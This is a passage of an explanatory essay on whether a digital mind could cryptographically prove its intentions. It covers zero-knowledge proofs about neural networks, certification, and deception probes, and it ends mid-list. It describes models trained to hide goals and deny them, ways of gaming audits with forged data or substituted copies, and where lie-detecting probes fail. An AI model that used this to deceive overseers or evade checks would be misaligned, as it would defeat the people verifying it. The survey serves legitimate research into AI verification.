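*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, showed that zero-knowledge proofs are possible for a huge class of statements known as NP. Every statement in NP has a *witness*, a reasonably short piece of evidence that lets a computer quickly confirm the statement, though finding the witness may be extremely hard. The result assumes that secure encryption functions exist, which nobody has proved but nearly all of modern cryptography also assumes.

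A map can illustrate their method. Suppose Vera knows how to color a map with three colors so that no two neighboring countries match, and wants to prove to a partner that such a coloring exists. She shuffles the three colors at random, so that red might become blue everywhere, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the color of each country. The partner picks a border at random, and Vera opens the commitments for the two countries on either side. The partner sees two different colors, which the shuffle has made random. They repeat the process with a new shuffle each round. If no valid coloring exists, at least one border must have matching colors, or something other than the three colors, on its two sides. On a map with 30 borders, a liar therefore has at least a one in 30 chance of being caught each round, and her chance of surviving 300 rounds is at most about one in 26,000.

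Computer scientists can translate any statement with a short checkable witness into a question about coloring, so this method works for all such statements. It would be very slow for a large statement, and practical systems use other methods.

Vera needs to prove that the state fixed by this cryptographic commitment satisfies predicate *P*. Her witness consists of the state, the random data she added to it and, if *P* is hard to check directly, a formal proof that the state satisfies *P*. The partner sees only the cryptographic commitment, the wording of *P* and the zero-knowledge proof.

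Strictly, Vera must prove that she *knows* such a state, not just that one exists. In the scheme above, the number 16 could stand for either bit, so an opening to 1 always exists. Only an honest prover knows that opening, and Schnorr's protocol proves this kind of knowledge.

A zero-knowledge proof also does not hide what follows from the statement it proves. If the partner has learned elsewhere that most minds satisfying *P* are about to change jobs, it will suspect from Vera's proof that she is about to change hers. The proof has leaked nothing beyond the truth of *P*, since the partner would have drawn the same conclusion if a trusted friend had told it that *P* was true.

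### Hidden rules of conduct

The closest worked-out case to Vera's comes from economics. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome, such as an auction that turns bids into a sale. The designer usually publishes the mechanism so that others can check it and complain if the designer breaks it. But publishing it can reveal too much. For example, a buyer who sees a seller's profit-maximizing price may be able to calculate the seller's costs.

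The traditional remedy is a trusted go-between. Canetti and colleagues retell how Goethe tried to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his works. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with cryptography. The designer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rule and a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has some stated property. The participants then make their reports. Finally, the designer announces the outcome and proves that the rule produces it from those reports, without ever revealing the rule.

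In the simplest example, a seller fixes a secret price, and a buyer then says how much the item is worth to her. If the price is at or below that value, the seller reveals it and they trade. Otherwise, the seller proves only that the price is higher.

Suppose prices run from 0 to 15, the secret price is 12 and the buyer says 9. The seller must show that the price is at least 10. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 10 is 1010, and a four-bit number is at least 1010 exactly when its first bit is 1 and its second or third bit is 1. The seller has published a cryptographic commitment to each bit. She proves that the first bit is 1 and that the second or third is 1, without revealing which.

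To prove the "or", the seller uses the fake transcripts described earlier. She runs two Schnorr proofs side by side, one for each bit, and lets the buyer choose only the sum of the two challenges. Her second bit is 1 and her third is 0, so she fakes the proof for the third bit by choosing its challenge in advance. The buyer's total then determines the challenge for the second bit, and she answers that challenge honestly. Both transcripts pass, and the buyer cannot tell which is fake. If both bits were 0, she would have to fake both proofs by choosing both challenges in advance, and they would almost certainly not add up to the buyer's total.

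In another of their examples, a seller proves something about the pricing rule itself. She sets one price for a 50% chance of getting an item and a second price for the remaining 50%. The buyer gets the first half if half of her stated value is at least the first price, and gets both if it is also at least the second. If the prices are 6 and 2, a buyer who values the item at 10 gets nothing by telling the truth, because half of 10 is less than 6. If she claims to value it at 12, she gets the item for 8 and gains 2. Telling the truth is always best for the buyer exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that her prices meet this condition, without revealing them, before the buyer says anything.

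These examples need so little computing that Canetti and colleagues think a smartwatch could run them. Canetti and colleagues also prove a general theorem that covers any mechanism whose designer has a reasonably short formal proof that it has the claimed property. The guarantees assume that certain standard problems are hard for computers to solve, that nobody has vastly more computing power than expected, and that nobody makes an extraordinarily lucky guess.

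Vera could use the same scheme. Her hidden rule would be the part of her mind that governs what she does with the designs, and its stated property would be that it never leads her to copy them if the partner shares them. She could then prove that each of her actions on the project followed the rule.

But an auction's outcome is public, because somebody receives the item and pays for it. If Vera secretly copies a design, her partner won't know to ask for a proof. Proofs about her actions therefore help only if the partner can see everything she does or a machine blocks any action that lacks a proof.

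The property is also harder to state. Canetti and colleagues observe that zero-knowledge proofs often lack real uses because it is unclear exactly what statement to prove. They add that precision is crucial when the verifier learns nothing else. Economists largely agree that the property to prove about a mechanism is that participants cannot expect to lose by taking part or to gain by misreporting, but there is no agreed formula for loyalty. The scheme also excludes cases where someone must judge whether a rule respects the spirit of a law as well as its letter. Canetti and colleagues assume that a designer who knows her rule has a property can prove it. That is reasonable for a pricing formula, but Vera may know that she does not mean to copy anything and still have no formal proof of it.

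The scheme also doesn't hide what the outcomes reveal. Canetti and colleagues write that, for one family of mechanisms, anyone who knows a single outcome and the participants' reports can recover all the hidden numbers in the rule.

### Credentials that someone else has signed

Zero-knowledge proofs are already much closer to everyday use for identity documents. *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026) describes a system that can use a digital driving license to prove a person is over a certain age without showing the license. For a 1,920-byte credential, producing the proof takes 92 milliseconds and checking it takes 23. The version Kaviani and Setty (2025) announced in November 2025 took 212 milliseconds to produce a proof.

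In the system described in Microsoft's blog post *Vega*, the issuer digitally signs the license, and the user's phone proves that it holds a license with a valid signature from that issuer and an early enough date of birth. The issuer does not have to change anything. The phone adds new randomness each time, so two websites cannot tell from their proofs that they have dealt with the same license. eid-privacy (2025) compares two other systems that work with existing credentials, Microsoft's Crescent and Google's Longfellow.

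All such systems prove what an issuer has signed, and the issuer may be wrong. If the licensing office recorded the wrong date of birth, the proof will still be valid, even though the person may be 16. But in the hidden-price example, the seller proves something about the price itself, so the buyer does not have to trust anyone's record of it.

No office certifies Vera's intentions, but an examiner could inspect her and sign a statement that she satisfies *P*. She could then use a system like Vega to prove that she holds such a statement while hiding everything else in it. This would take little computation, but the examiner would have seen her mind and the partner would have to trust the examiner's judgment. Proving the predicate directly from her state avoids both problems but requires far more computation. If her state took up a terabyte, it would be about 500 million times the size of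 the driving license, and the proof would have to cover calculations on it instead of just reading a date. Researchers have begun to produce proofs of this kind for neural networks.

Vega also ties each proof to a particular phone. The phone's secure hardware holds a secret key and uses it to sign a new random number from the website, so a thief who has copied only the license cannot use it. Vera needs this more than a driver does. If she keeps her key in her own memory, every copy of her has it too, and the partner cannot tell whether the copy that supplied the proof is the one that will see the designs.

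## Zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks: methods and costs

Neural networks are the closest thing to Vera that anyone has proved statements about. A network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple curved function. Large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, have billions of weights and other parameters. Vera may not be a neural network, but the same proof methods should apply to any program made of similar steps.

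### Turning a network into equations

Networks normally run on decimals that the computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations slightly affects the result. That small difference can change a token, and Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed token changes every later token. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so the prover multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.374 becomes 37.

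The proof is then about the rounded network. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg found that the rounded network's first choice of token differed from the original's at about one position in seven. On two other models, rounding changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than two percentage points. A rounded Vera might therefore be about as capable as the original but sometimes act differently. The partner should therefore insist that the rounded Vera does the work.

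As in Schnorr's protocol, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, so a prover can cheat if the numbers grow too large. With the prime 23, 5 × 5 = 25 leaves a remainder of 2, and a prover could pass off 2 as the answer. Solberg uses a prime of about two billion because small numbers are fast to compute with, but has to prove for each step that the true values stay below it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a 77-digit prime, which leaves plenty of room for large values but makes each operation slower.

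### Checking a long sum with a few questions

Most of a network's computation is multiplying tables of numbers. The partner can't redo the sums this involves, because that would take as long as running the network and would require the weights. The *sumcheck protocol* lets the partner check a sum by asking about a few random points.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the inputs 2, 3, 3 and 4. The prover claims that the products add up to 2 + 6 + 9 + 16 = 33. Two binary digits, *x* and *y*, label the four positions in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. The formula 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives the weights, and 2 + *x* + *y* gives the inputs. These formulas also have values at points outside these four positions, such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 4, and the protocol depends on those values. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.

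1. The prover adds up the products for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 but leaves *x* open, which gives 8 + 13*x* + 4*x*². The verifier checks that the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 8 and 25, add up to 33.
2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 3, where the formula gives 83. The prover must now show that the products at *x* = 3 add up to 83.
3. The prover sends 35 + 12*y* + *y*². The values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 are 35 and 48, which do add up to 83.
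4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 4, where this formula gives 99. At the point (3, 4) the weight formula gives 11 and the input formula gives 9. Since 11 × 9 = 99, the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed 34 would have to start with a false formula, such as 8 + 14*x* + 4*x*². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 34, but at *x* = 3 it gives 86 instead of 83, so the prover has to defend another false total, and finally a false product. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two of the 101 possible values of *x*. The prover therefore has at most a 2 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round, or about 4 per cent over both. With a 77-digit prime the chance is negligible. A sum of a million products takes twenty rounds, because each round deals with one binary digit.

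The verifier still needs the two values at the last point. The prover has already fixed the weights with a cryptographic commitment that it can open at a single point, so it can prove that their formula gives 11 there without revealing the table of weights. The layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so the claim that their formula gives 9 becomes the next claim to prove. In the design of Liang and colleagues, the proof works backwards in this way from the network's output to its original input, which the verifier knows.

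The exchange above is not yet zero-knowledge, because 8 + 13*x* + 4*x*² depends on the weights. Liang and colleagues hide such formulas behind random masks. Solberg's system is intended for networks with public weights, so it leaves the masks out. Solberg estimates that it would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. A digital mind that produced one proof a minute would reach that number in about two weeks.

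### Looking up the curved functions

The nonlinear functions between layers are hard to write as short equations, so the prover uses a public table of their inputs and outputs and shows that every input-output pair in the calculation appears in it.

One common function replaces negative numbers with zero. A tiny table for it contains the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the network uses the first pair once and the last pair twice. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and merges each pair into the input plus ten times the output. The table becomes −1, 0, 11 and 22, and the network's entries become −1, 22 and 22. The verifier then picks a second random number, *β*, and checks that

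1/(*β* − 1) + 1/(*β* + 22) + 1/(*β* + 22) = 1/(*β* − 1) + 2/(*β* + 22).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the network used that entry. If the prover had included the false pair (−1, 1), which merges into 9, the left side would contain 1/(*β* + 9), and the right side could match it only by chance. The verifier can check both sums with the sumcheck protocol instead of adding them up.

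The check can miss a false pair when the number of lookups exceeds the prime. In arithmetic with remainders after division by 101, for example, 101 copies of any fraction add up to zero, so the check would miss a false pair used exactly 101 times. Solberg's largest proofs contain about 700 billion lookups but use a prime of only two billion, so the system checks the lookups in smaller batches.

Larger tables give more accurate results. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries, with a measured average error of 0.026 per cent for one widely used function. For exponentials, Liang and colleagues split each number into digits and multiply the results from several small tables, since *e*^(*a*+*b*) = *e*^*a* × *e*^*b*. Even so, the step that uses exponentials takes more than half of their proving time on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

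### Three things to prove about a network

A prover can use these tools to show that a particular output came from a particular network, or that the network reaches a given score on a set of test inputs. The most ambitious proofs show that the network's behavior stays within bounds for every input in some region, including untested ones. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves such bounds with a system called PANDA.

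| Statement | Source | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of an output | Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
| Score on test inputs | Liang and colleagues | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds for the covered operations | Under half a second |
| Score on test inputs | Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the covered operations | Under half a second |
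| Bounds over a region | Zhong and colleagues | 2.9 million | About 5 minutes | About 10 seconds |

These times come from different hardware, and each leaves something out. Solberg timed complete proofs on one graphics processor, but without zero knowledge. Zhong and colleagues also timed versions without zero knowledge, on a single processor core, and estimate that adding zero knowledge would multiply the proving time by a small constant. The figures for test scores are sums of separately timed parts.

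### Proving where an output came from

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove an output of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes or less. Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times as fast per parameter and token. Proving an answer still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it, but proving 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents at public computing prices.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide the weights of models at this scale. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that produces such proofs for a model with about 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. By default, each proof covers one token. To keep the weights hidden, one cryptographic commitment to them can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

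*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster check. The company running the network first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the value of every neuron. The client picks a random output neuron, and the company opens its value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them, so the client can recompute that one sum. The client then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, working back to the input. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the company's share of the work takes about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same machine.

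In their experiments, this check always caught a company that had run a noticeably different network. It is much weaker against a careful forger. If the forger alters a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, any one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it, so the client would need at least 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of finding the change. Each path also exposes real weights and values, so Vera would have to disclose parts of her own network to use this faster method.

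Wang saves work differently, by dividing the proof into layers and letting an auditor check only some of them. The weights stay hidden, and the checked layers get the full guarantee, but the others get none. If the auditor checks a random half of the layers, a company that always tampers with one layer has a 50 per cent chance of escaping each audit and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping five in a row. Even these proofs are slow. Wang projects 14 minutes for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but measured complete blocks only for networks much narrower than its smallest version. Sealed hardware that signs a statement of which program ran would take less computation, if the partner trusts the hardware.

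### Choosing the test after the mind is fixed

A company could prove that it trained a network properly by proving every step of the training. Kaizen, a 2024 system, did this for a network of 10 million parameters but needed about 15 minutes per step, which is too slow for a training run with many thousands of steps. Liang and colleagues instead prove only how well the finished network does on a test.

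The auditor first announces what it will measure and which scores it will accept. The company then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the network's weights. The auditor chooses the test inputs only after this commitment, because a company that knew them in advance could train the network to pass. The company runs the network on the inputs and proves the score. The score can measure how well the network predicts text, how differently it treats two groups of people, or how often it refuses dangerous requests. The auditor learns the score itself, which is more than the single bit Vera would want to reveal, but the company could hide the score by proving only that it lies in the accepted range.

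Liang and colleagues estimated the time for a complete proof by running each type of operation on artificial data of the right dimensions, then adding up the times according to how often each model uses it. They measured the multiplications directly but estimated some of the other times from curves fitted to smaller measurements. The totals exclude the cryptographic commitment to the weights, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At the rate they report, the commitment would take about half an hour for a model of 13 billion parameters. The company makes the commitment once for each version of the network, however many tests follow.

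Vera's partner could use the same procedure. Once she had fixed her state, it would write a hundred situations in which she could copy the designs, and she would prove that she copies them in none. If she would copy in one situation out of twenty, she would pass a hundred random tests only 0.6 per cent of the time. If she would copy in one out of a thousand, she would pass about 90 per cent of the time, even though a copier may need only one good opportunity.

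### Proving something about inputs nobody has tried

A proof of bounds avoids this weakness within the region it covers. Zhong and colleagues prove *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to a particular input can't change the network's answer. For example, if a network reads an image as a 7, they prove that it will still answer 7 when every pixel changes by up to a fixed amount.

There are too many possible changes to check individually, so the method uses straight lines to bound each neuron's output. Suppose the sum entering a neuron can be anything from −1 to 3, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is 0 at one end and 3 at the other. Because the function never bends downwards, the straight line joining these two points lies above it between them. Checking the two endpoints therefore gives an upper limit for every input in the range. For the S-shaped functions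 that some networks use, Zhong and colleagues prove that checks at four points are enough. Combining the lines layer by layer gives limits on the final scores. If those limits guarantee that the score for 7 stays higher than all the others, the answer cannot change.

Finding good lines takes a long search, but the prover can do this outside the proof and then prove only that the lines are valid. FairProof, an earlier system for a similar property, handled networks with only about 100 parameters because its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. PANDA's proving time grows far more slowly, so it can handle 2.9 million parameters.

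The method sometimes fails for robust networks because straight lines follow a curve only loosely. An honest Vera could therefore satisfy her predicate and still be unable to prove it this way. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the exact answer.

The largest network in the test-score estimates has 13 billion parameters, about 4,500 times as many as PANDA's. For simple networks like the ones in these tests, proving time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, while the number of parameters grows with the square. Widening the layers until the network had 13 billion parameters would therefore multiply the proving time by about 300,000, from five minutes to nearly three years on the same processor core. More processors would shorten this, but the lines might also become too loose to prove anything useful.

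Each of these proofs also covers only a small region, made up of slight changes to one input that both sides chose in advance. Vera's predicate covers every situation in which the partner shares its designs, and nobody knows how to describe all those situations as slight changes to one input. Even a proof that covered them all would not settle whether the property it established amounts to an intention.

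### What a certificate takes for granted

A mathematically sound proof can still produce a worthless certificate, because the certificate also depends on several things the proof does not check.

These proofs are reliable only if the cryptography is secure and the software is correct. The systems of Liang and colleagues and of Wang depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, while Solberg's depends on secure hash functions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's protocol has a computer-checked proof of soundness, but that its developers have only tested the programs that implement it.

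Rounding must not change the property being proved. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, PANDA confirmed every claim that the original method had confirmed, but they have no proof that it always will. A competing system, Azkaban, guarantees that rounding is harmless, but Zhong and colleagues say it is slower and produces much larger proofs.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certificate based on a test also requires test inputs that are independent of both the network and its training data. Certified models have failed when assumptions like this did not hold. The partner therefore can't take its test situations from a public collection, and once Vera has seen them, it needs new ones to test a changed version of her.

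Finally, the network that does the work has to be the one that passed. The partner could require a proof with every output that it came from the certified weights, though this would take many times the original computation. This is harder with a mind that learns, because the certificate does not cover its weights once they change. If Vera had a trillion weights of one byte each, a new cryptographic commitment to them would take between 34 and 39 hours on Liang and colleagues' machine, at the rate they report.

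## From a proven property to a proven intention

Suppose Vera's partner receives a flawless zero-knowledge proof and concludes that she intends it no harm. The proof establishes only that the state fixed by her cryptographic commitment satisfies predicate *P*. To get from there to her future conduct, the partner needs three further premises:

1. *P* captures the intention, so a mind that satisfies it will not copy the designs.
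2. The state that Vera proved this about is the one that will act.
3. That state will not change its intention before it acts.

Cryptography alone guarantees none of these. Even if all three hold, they show only that she will not copy, which is a narrower claim than that she intends no harm.

### What 300 clean trials show

The simplest predicate concerns behavior, such as copying nothing in the hundred test situations described earlier. Suppose the partner gives Vera 300 tests instead. If she would copy in 1 per cent of situations, she has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all, so if she passes, the partner can be fairly confident that her failure rate is below 1 per cent. But if the rate is 0.1 per cent, she has a 74 per cent chance of passing, and a 63 per cent chance of copying at least once in a project with a thousand similar decisions.

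Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean trials, and even then only if the tests resemble the work. A copier might wait for a single occasion, such as the day the final design arrives while the access log is down. If one in a million of the partner's test situations matched that occasion, 300 trials would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. If Vera could tell tests from real work, as in the undetectable deviations discussed earlier, no number of trials would help.

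Test results can mislead even about ordinary situations. In one attack by Luck and colleagues, a company certified that its model was over 99 per cent accurate on the auditor's data, though it was less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked correctly, but the company had trained the model on data forged to suit the audit. The researchers examined nine published certification systems and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

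A certificate should therefore state what its issuer tested. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies that reconstructed parts of a language model match the originals, and ties each certificate to particular files and prompts. One run on GPT-2 used two prompts. Andric describes such certificates as evidence about the tested inputs, not a guarantee for all future ones.

### Looking for the intention inside

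The partner could instead examine Vera's *activations*, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network as it runs. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognize something from these numbers, often by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Including one such sum in a proof of the whole computation would add little work. The predicate might then be that the score from a probe for plans to copy stays below a threshold while Vera considers the partner's offer.

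Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and deliberately did not try to detect deceptive intent. In one experiment, they trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny having this goal. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials and 2 per cent of its honest denials of other goals. Someone reading only the text could not have told these apart, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another.

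If a probe for copying worked this well, and twenty of a hundred minds like Vera were honest, about 19.6 honest minds and 4.8 copiers would pass. A mind that passed would have an 80 per cent chance of being honest. Under the original payoffs, that is easily enough for the partner to share, but it falls short of the 91 per cent needed when betrayal would leave the partner with −20.

The same probe flagged only 2 per cent of the model's denials of the cloud company goal when the customer used the free service, where the model had learned to behave normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona active in those conversations may "believe" it has no hidden goal. With another model, the probe did little better than guessing until the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. So to find an intention to copy, the partner may have to put Vera in the situation that would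 activate it, which brings back the problem of choosing test situations.

A probe for lies can also miss a copier who thinks she is doing the right thing. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two equally hostile models. In the middle layers, its probes flagged 96 per cent of cases for the model that concealed its hostility, 21 per cent for the one that rationalized it, and 33 per cent for the honest base model. If Vera believed that the designs belonged to everyone, she might sincerely say that she meant no harm. The partner should therefore ask whether she will copy them, because she could not deny that without lying.

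*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody can yet properly test a detector of deceptive intent itself, because such a test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a secret agent may be writing fiction. When the researchers told Gemini, Google's model, that it was a rival model called Qwen, it usually kept saying so when questioned, and they think the instruction had probably changed its belief about itself. Detecting known falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, is easier, but Smith and colleagues argue that it raises similar questions about what a model believes.

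A probe may also measure something that has little effect on behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in a model with 9 billion parameters. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 per cent of answers, but shifted the probe's reading about five times as far as the first removal did. Someone could therefore alter the reading considerably while leaving most of the behavior intact. An intention, in the sense used here, settles what a mind will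 do, so a predicate based on a probe needs evidence from experiments like these as well as accurate readings.

A given probe can miss some differences between minds. For example, a probe that reads only the sum of two activations gives the same reading for 3 and 1 as for 1 and 3. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) also proves that, under standard assumptions, two models with identical outputs can store the same information in different coordinates in their final layers. A probe trained on one model may therefore give meaningless readings on another until someone translates between their coordinates. If Vera's builder supplies the translation, the partner must check the translation too.

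Training probes on more varied data fixes some of their failures. Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes that failed on unfamiliar writing styles became almost perfect after training on more varied styles. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained only on obedient behavior scored close to zero on deceptive behavior, while one trained on both was perfect at the final layer. So a bad reading may reflect the probe's training more than the mind being read. But if Vera has never betrayed her partner, the partner has no examples of her doing so to train a probe on.

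For now, probes give useful evidence about whether a mind is knowingly saying something false at a particular moment. A conditional plan that isn't active is much harder to detect, and that is what Vera's partner worries about.

### Proving which Vera will act

The second premise depends on what the proof is bound to, which could be any of three things.

| Bound to | What the partner can establish | What could still go wrong |
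|---|---|---|
| A stored state | A particular file satisfies *P* | Vera's employer runs another file |
| A request | This key-holder may open a certain design now | A different action follows the approval |
| A running process | The process receiving the design runs the certified state | The design leaks out of the process, or the hardware is compromised |

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, describe how to bind a proof to a request. The agent proves that it holds a certain secret key and that its request satisfies a policy, without revealing its private credentials. The proof covers the requested action, a time and a number that works only once, so Vera could not use Monday's permission to open another file on Tuesday. But as they point out, a committed request is not an internal intention, and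 nothing in the proof makes the agent carry out the request. The proof is complete before the agent acts, so something else has to check the action as it happens.

Copying makes this worse, because Vera's employer could use one copy that satisfies *P* to produce the proofs and give the designs to another copy altered to steal them. If the altered copy did the work in only one session out of fifty, a partner that checked fifty random sessions would miss it 36 per cent of the time, even if every check were perfect.

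Companies that sell access to AI models could already do something similar. *CertClaim* (2026) considers a provider that advertises one model but serves another in some or all sessions, and adapts to the auditor. It reports that existing checks either flag honest providers that have made permitted changes or miss models derived from the advertised one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also describes output-only checks as limited.

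Attaching a proof to every output, as described earlier, would expose a substitute that answered in Vera's place, but not a second copy that read the designs and sent nothing to the partner. To prevent a second copy from reading the designs, the partner has to control who can read them as well as who does the work.

A *trusted execution environment*, the sealed hardware mentioned earlier, could help. It hides a running program from the hardware's owner. It could also create a secret key and sign a statement that only the certified Vera can use that key. The partner would then encrypt the designs so that only this key could open them, and an altered copy of Vera elsewhere could not read them. But the partner would have to trust the hardware's maker, and the hardware would have to stop Vera from passing the designs or the key to anyone else.

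An exact copy of the certified Vera is less of a problem at first, because it has the same state and so satisfies the same predicate. But the two copies then have different experiences, and each may change its mind.

### Proving that a mind has changed only a little

Vera could produce a new proof of *P* after every change, but this may be expensive. A cheaper method might be to prove that she has changed very little since the last full proof. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, do this for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They use cryptographic commitments to the old and new weights, and prove one of three limits without revealing either set:

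- Only a certain number of weights have changed.
- The changes are small in total, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares.
- The changes have low rank, which means that a few short lists of numbers can generate them all.

A small example shows how the low-rank proof works. Suppose four weights in a two-by-two table change by 1 and 2 in the top row and by 3 and 6 in the bottom row. Multiplying two short lists, the column (1, 3) and the row (1, 2), gives all four changes. The prover can write the table of changes as 1 + 2*y* + 3*x* + 6*xy* and the product of the lists as (1 + 3*x*)(1 + 2*y*). Once the prover has fixed the weights and the lists, the verifier picks a random point, as in the sumcheck protocol. At *x* = 2 and *y* = 5, both formulas give 77. If the last change had been 5 instead of 6, the first formula would have given 67, and the two would not have matched.

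Shang and colleagues report that a complete proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, takes about six minutes to produce and about a hundredth of a second to check. Their prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so these times are only a guide. They also prove that changes without a simple structure cannot have such short proofs if the proofs must be secure against unlimited computing power.

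In their tests, the system rejected every update that exceeded its permitted rank or number of changed weights, and 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted size. To check size, it adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this forty times, and rejects the update if any sum exceeds a cutoff. Their formula sets the cutoff for forty sums at about 4.4 times the permitted size. This check seems weaker than they claim, because if only one weight has changed, every sum is as large as that change, whatever the signs. A single weight could therefore change by four times the limit and always pass.

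A correct proof of this kind bounds the change to Vera's weights but reveals little about her behavior. If she is almost undecided about copying, a tiny change could reverse her decision. The proof would be more useful if the original certificate showed a safety margin. If her score for copying is at least 2 below the threshold for copying, and a change to her weights can raise that score by at most 10 times the size of the change, then any change smaller than 0.2 is safe. For a large network, however, the known bounds on how much a weight change can raise the score may be far too loose to help.

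Small changes also add up. If Vera could change by 0.1 each week, measured from the week before, she could change by 5.2 in a year. She should therefore prove that she is still close to the state that passed the full examination, no matter how many smaller proofs she has made since.

Vera might read something during the project that changes her intention without changing her weights. The model that promoted the cloud company had the same weights for business and free users, and a line in its instructions determined how it behaved. To rule out such a change in Vera, the original predicate would have to cover everything she could read, or the partner would have to certify her memories as well as her weights.

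### The price of never changing one's mind

Vera could avoid most of these problems by making herself unable to change her intention, but this might harm her or other people. For example, the designs might reveal a dangerous fault that she could report only by copying a page for a safety regulator. If there is a chance *r* that keeping the promise will leave her 40 worse off than breaking it, the promise is worth making only if 40*r* is less than the 2 she gains by being believed, so *r* must be below 5 per cent.

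She could add an exception for reports to the regulator. But someone would have to define a dangerous fault precisely enough for a computer to check, and a copier might exploit any mistake in the definition. She could instead promise to warn the partner before changing her mind. That would protect designs she has not yet seen, but not those she already remembers. Unlike a human, she could agree to return to a mental snapshot from before the project if she revised her intention. She would then forget the designs, along with everything else that had happened since.

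### Human promises work without any of this

Humans cannot prove a precise claim about their own minds, and they change constantly. Yet they lend each other money and share trade secrets. It might seem unreasonable to demand so much more from Vera.

The objection is partly right, because the partner does not need certainty. Suppose each of the three premises independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding. All three then hold with a probability of about 73 per cent. If any fails, suppose the proof tells the partner nothing, and Vera is honest with the original probability of one in five. She is then honest with an overall probability of 78 per cent, and sharing is worth about 2.3 to the partner, compared with 1 for holding back. But if betrayal would leave the partner with −20, each premise would need a probability of just over 96 per cent for sharing to be worth as much as holding back.

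Human promises also depend on the law, reputation and the prospect of future dealings, all of which could support Vera's promise too. A proof that would be too weak on its own might be enough if she also faced a large fine for copying.

But with humans, much of the second and third premises can be taken for granted. The person who makes a promise is normally the one who later has to keep it, and nobody can swap her for an altered copy overnight. Her character usually changes slowly enough for her past conduct to be a useful guide. Vera's partner could have worked with her successfully for ten years and still know very little about a version her employer edited this morning.

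## Inspectors that see the whole mind and report one answer

If the partner hired a person to read Vera's whole mind, that person would still know afterwards about her plan to leave her employer. In a *sealed inspection*, a program reads her mind instead, and the machine then erases everything, including the program's memory, except the agreed answer. Nobody has to turn the intention into a formula first, because the program has access to her whole mind and can use any kind of evidence.

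### The procedure and who relies on whom

1. Vera and the partner agree on the question, the inspecting program and the permitted answers, here "pass" and "fail".
2. A sealed machine loads the program and sends both sides evidence that it has done so.
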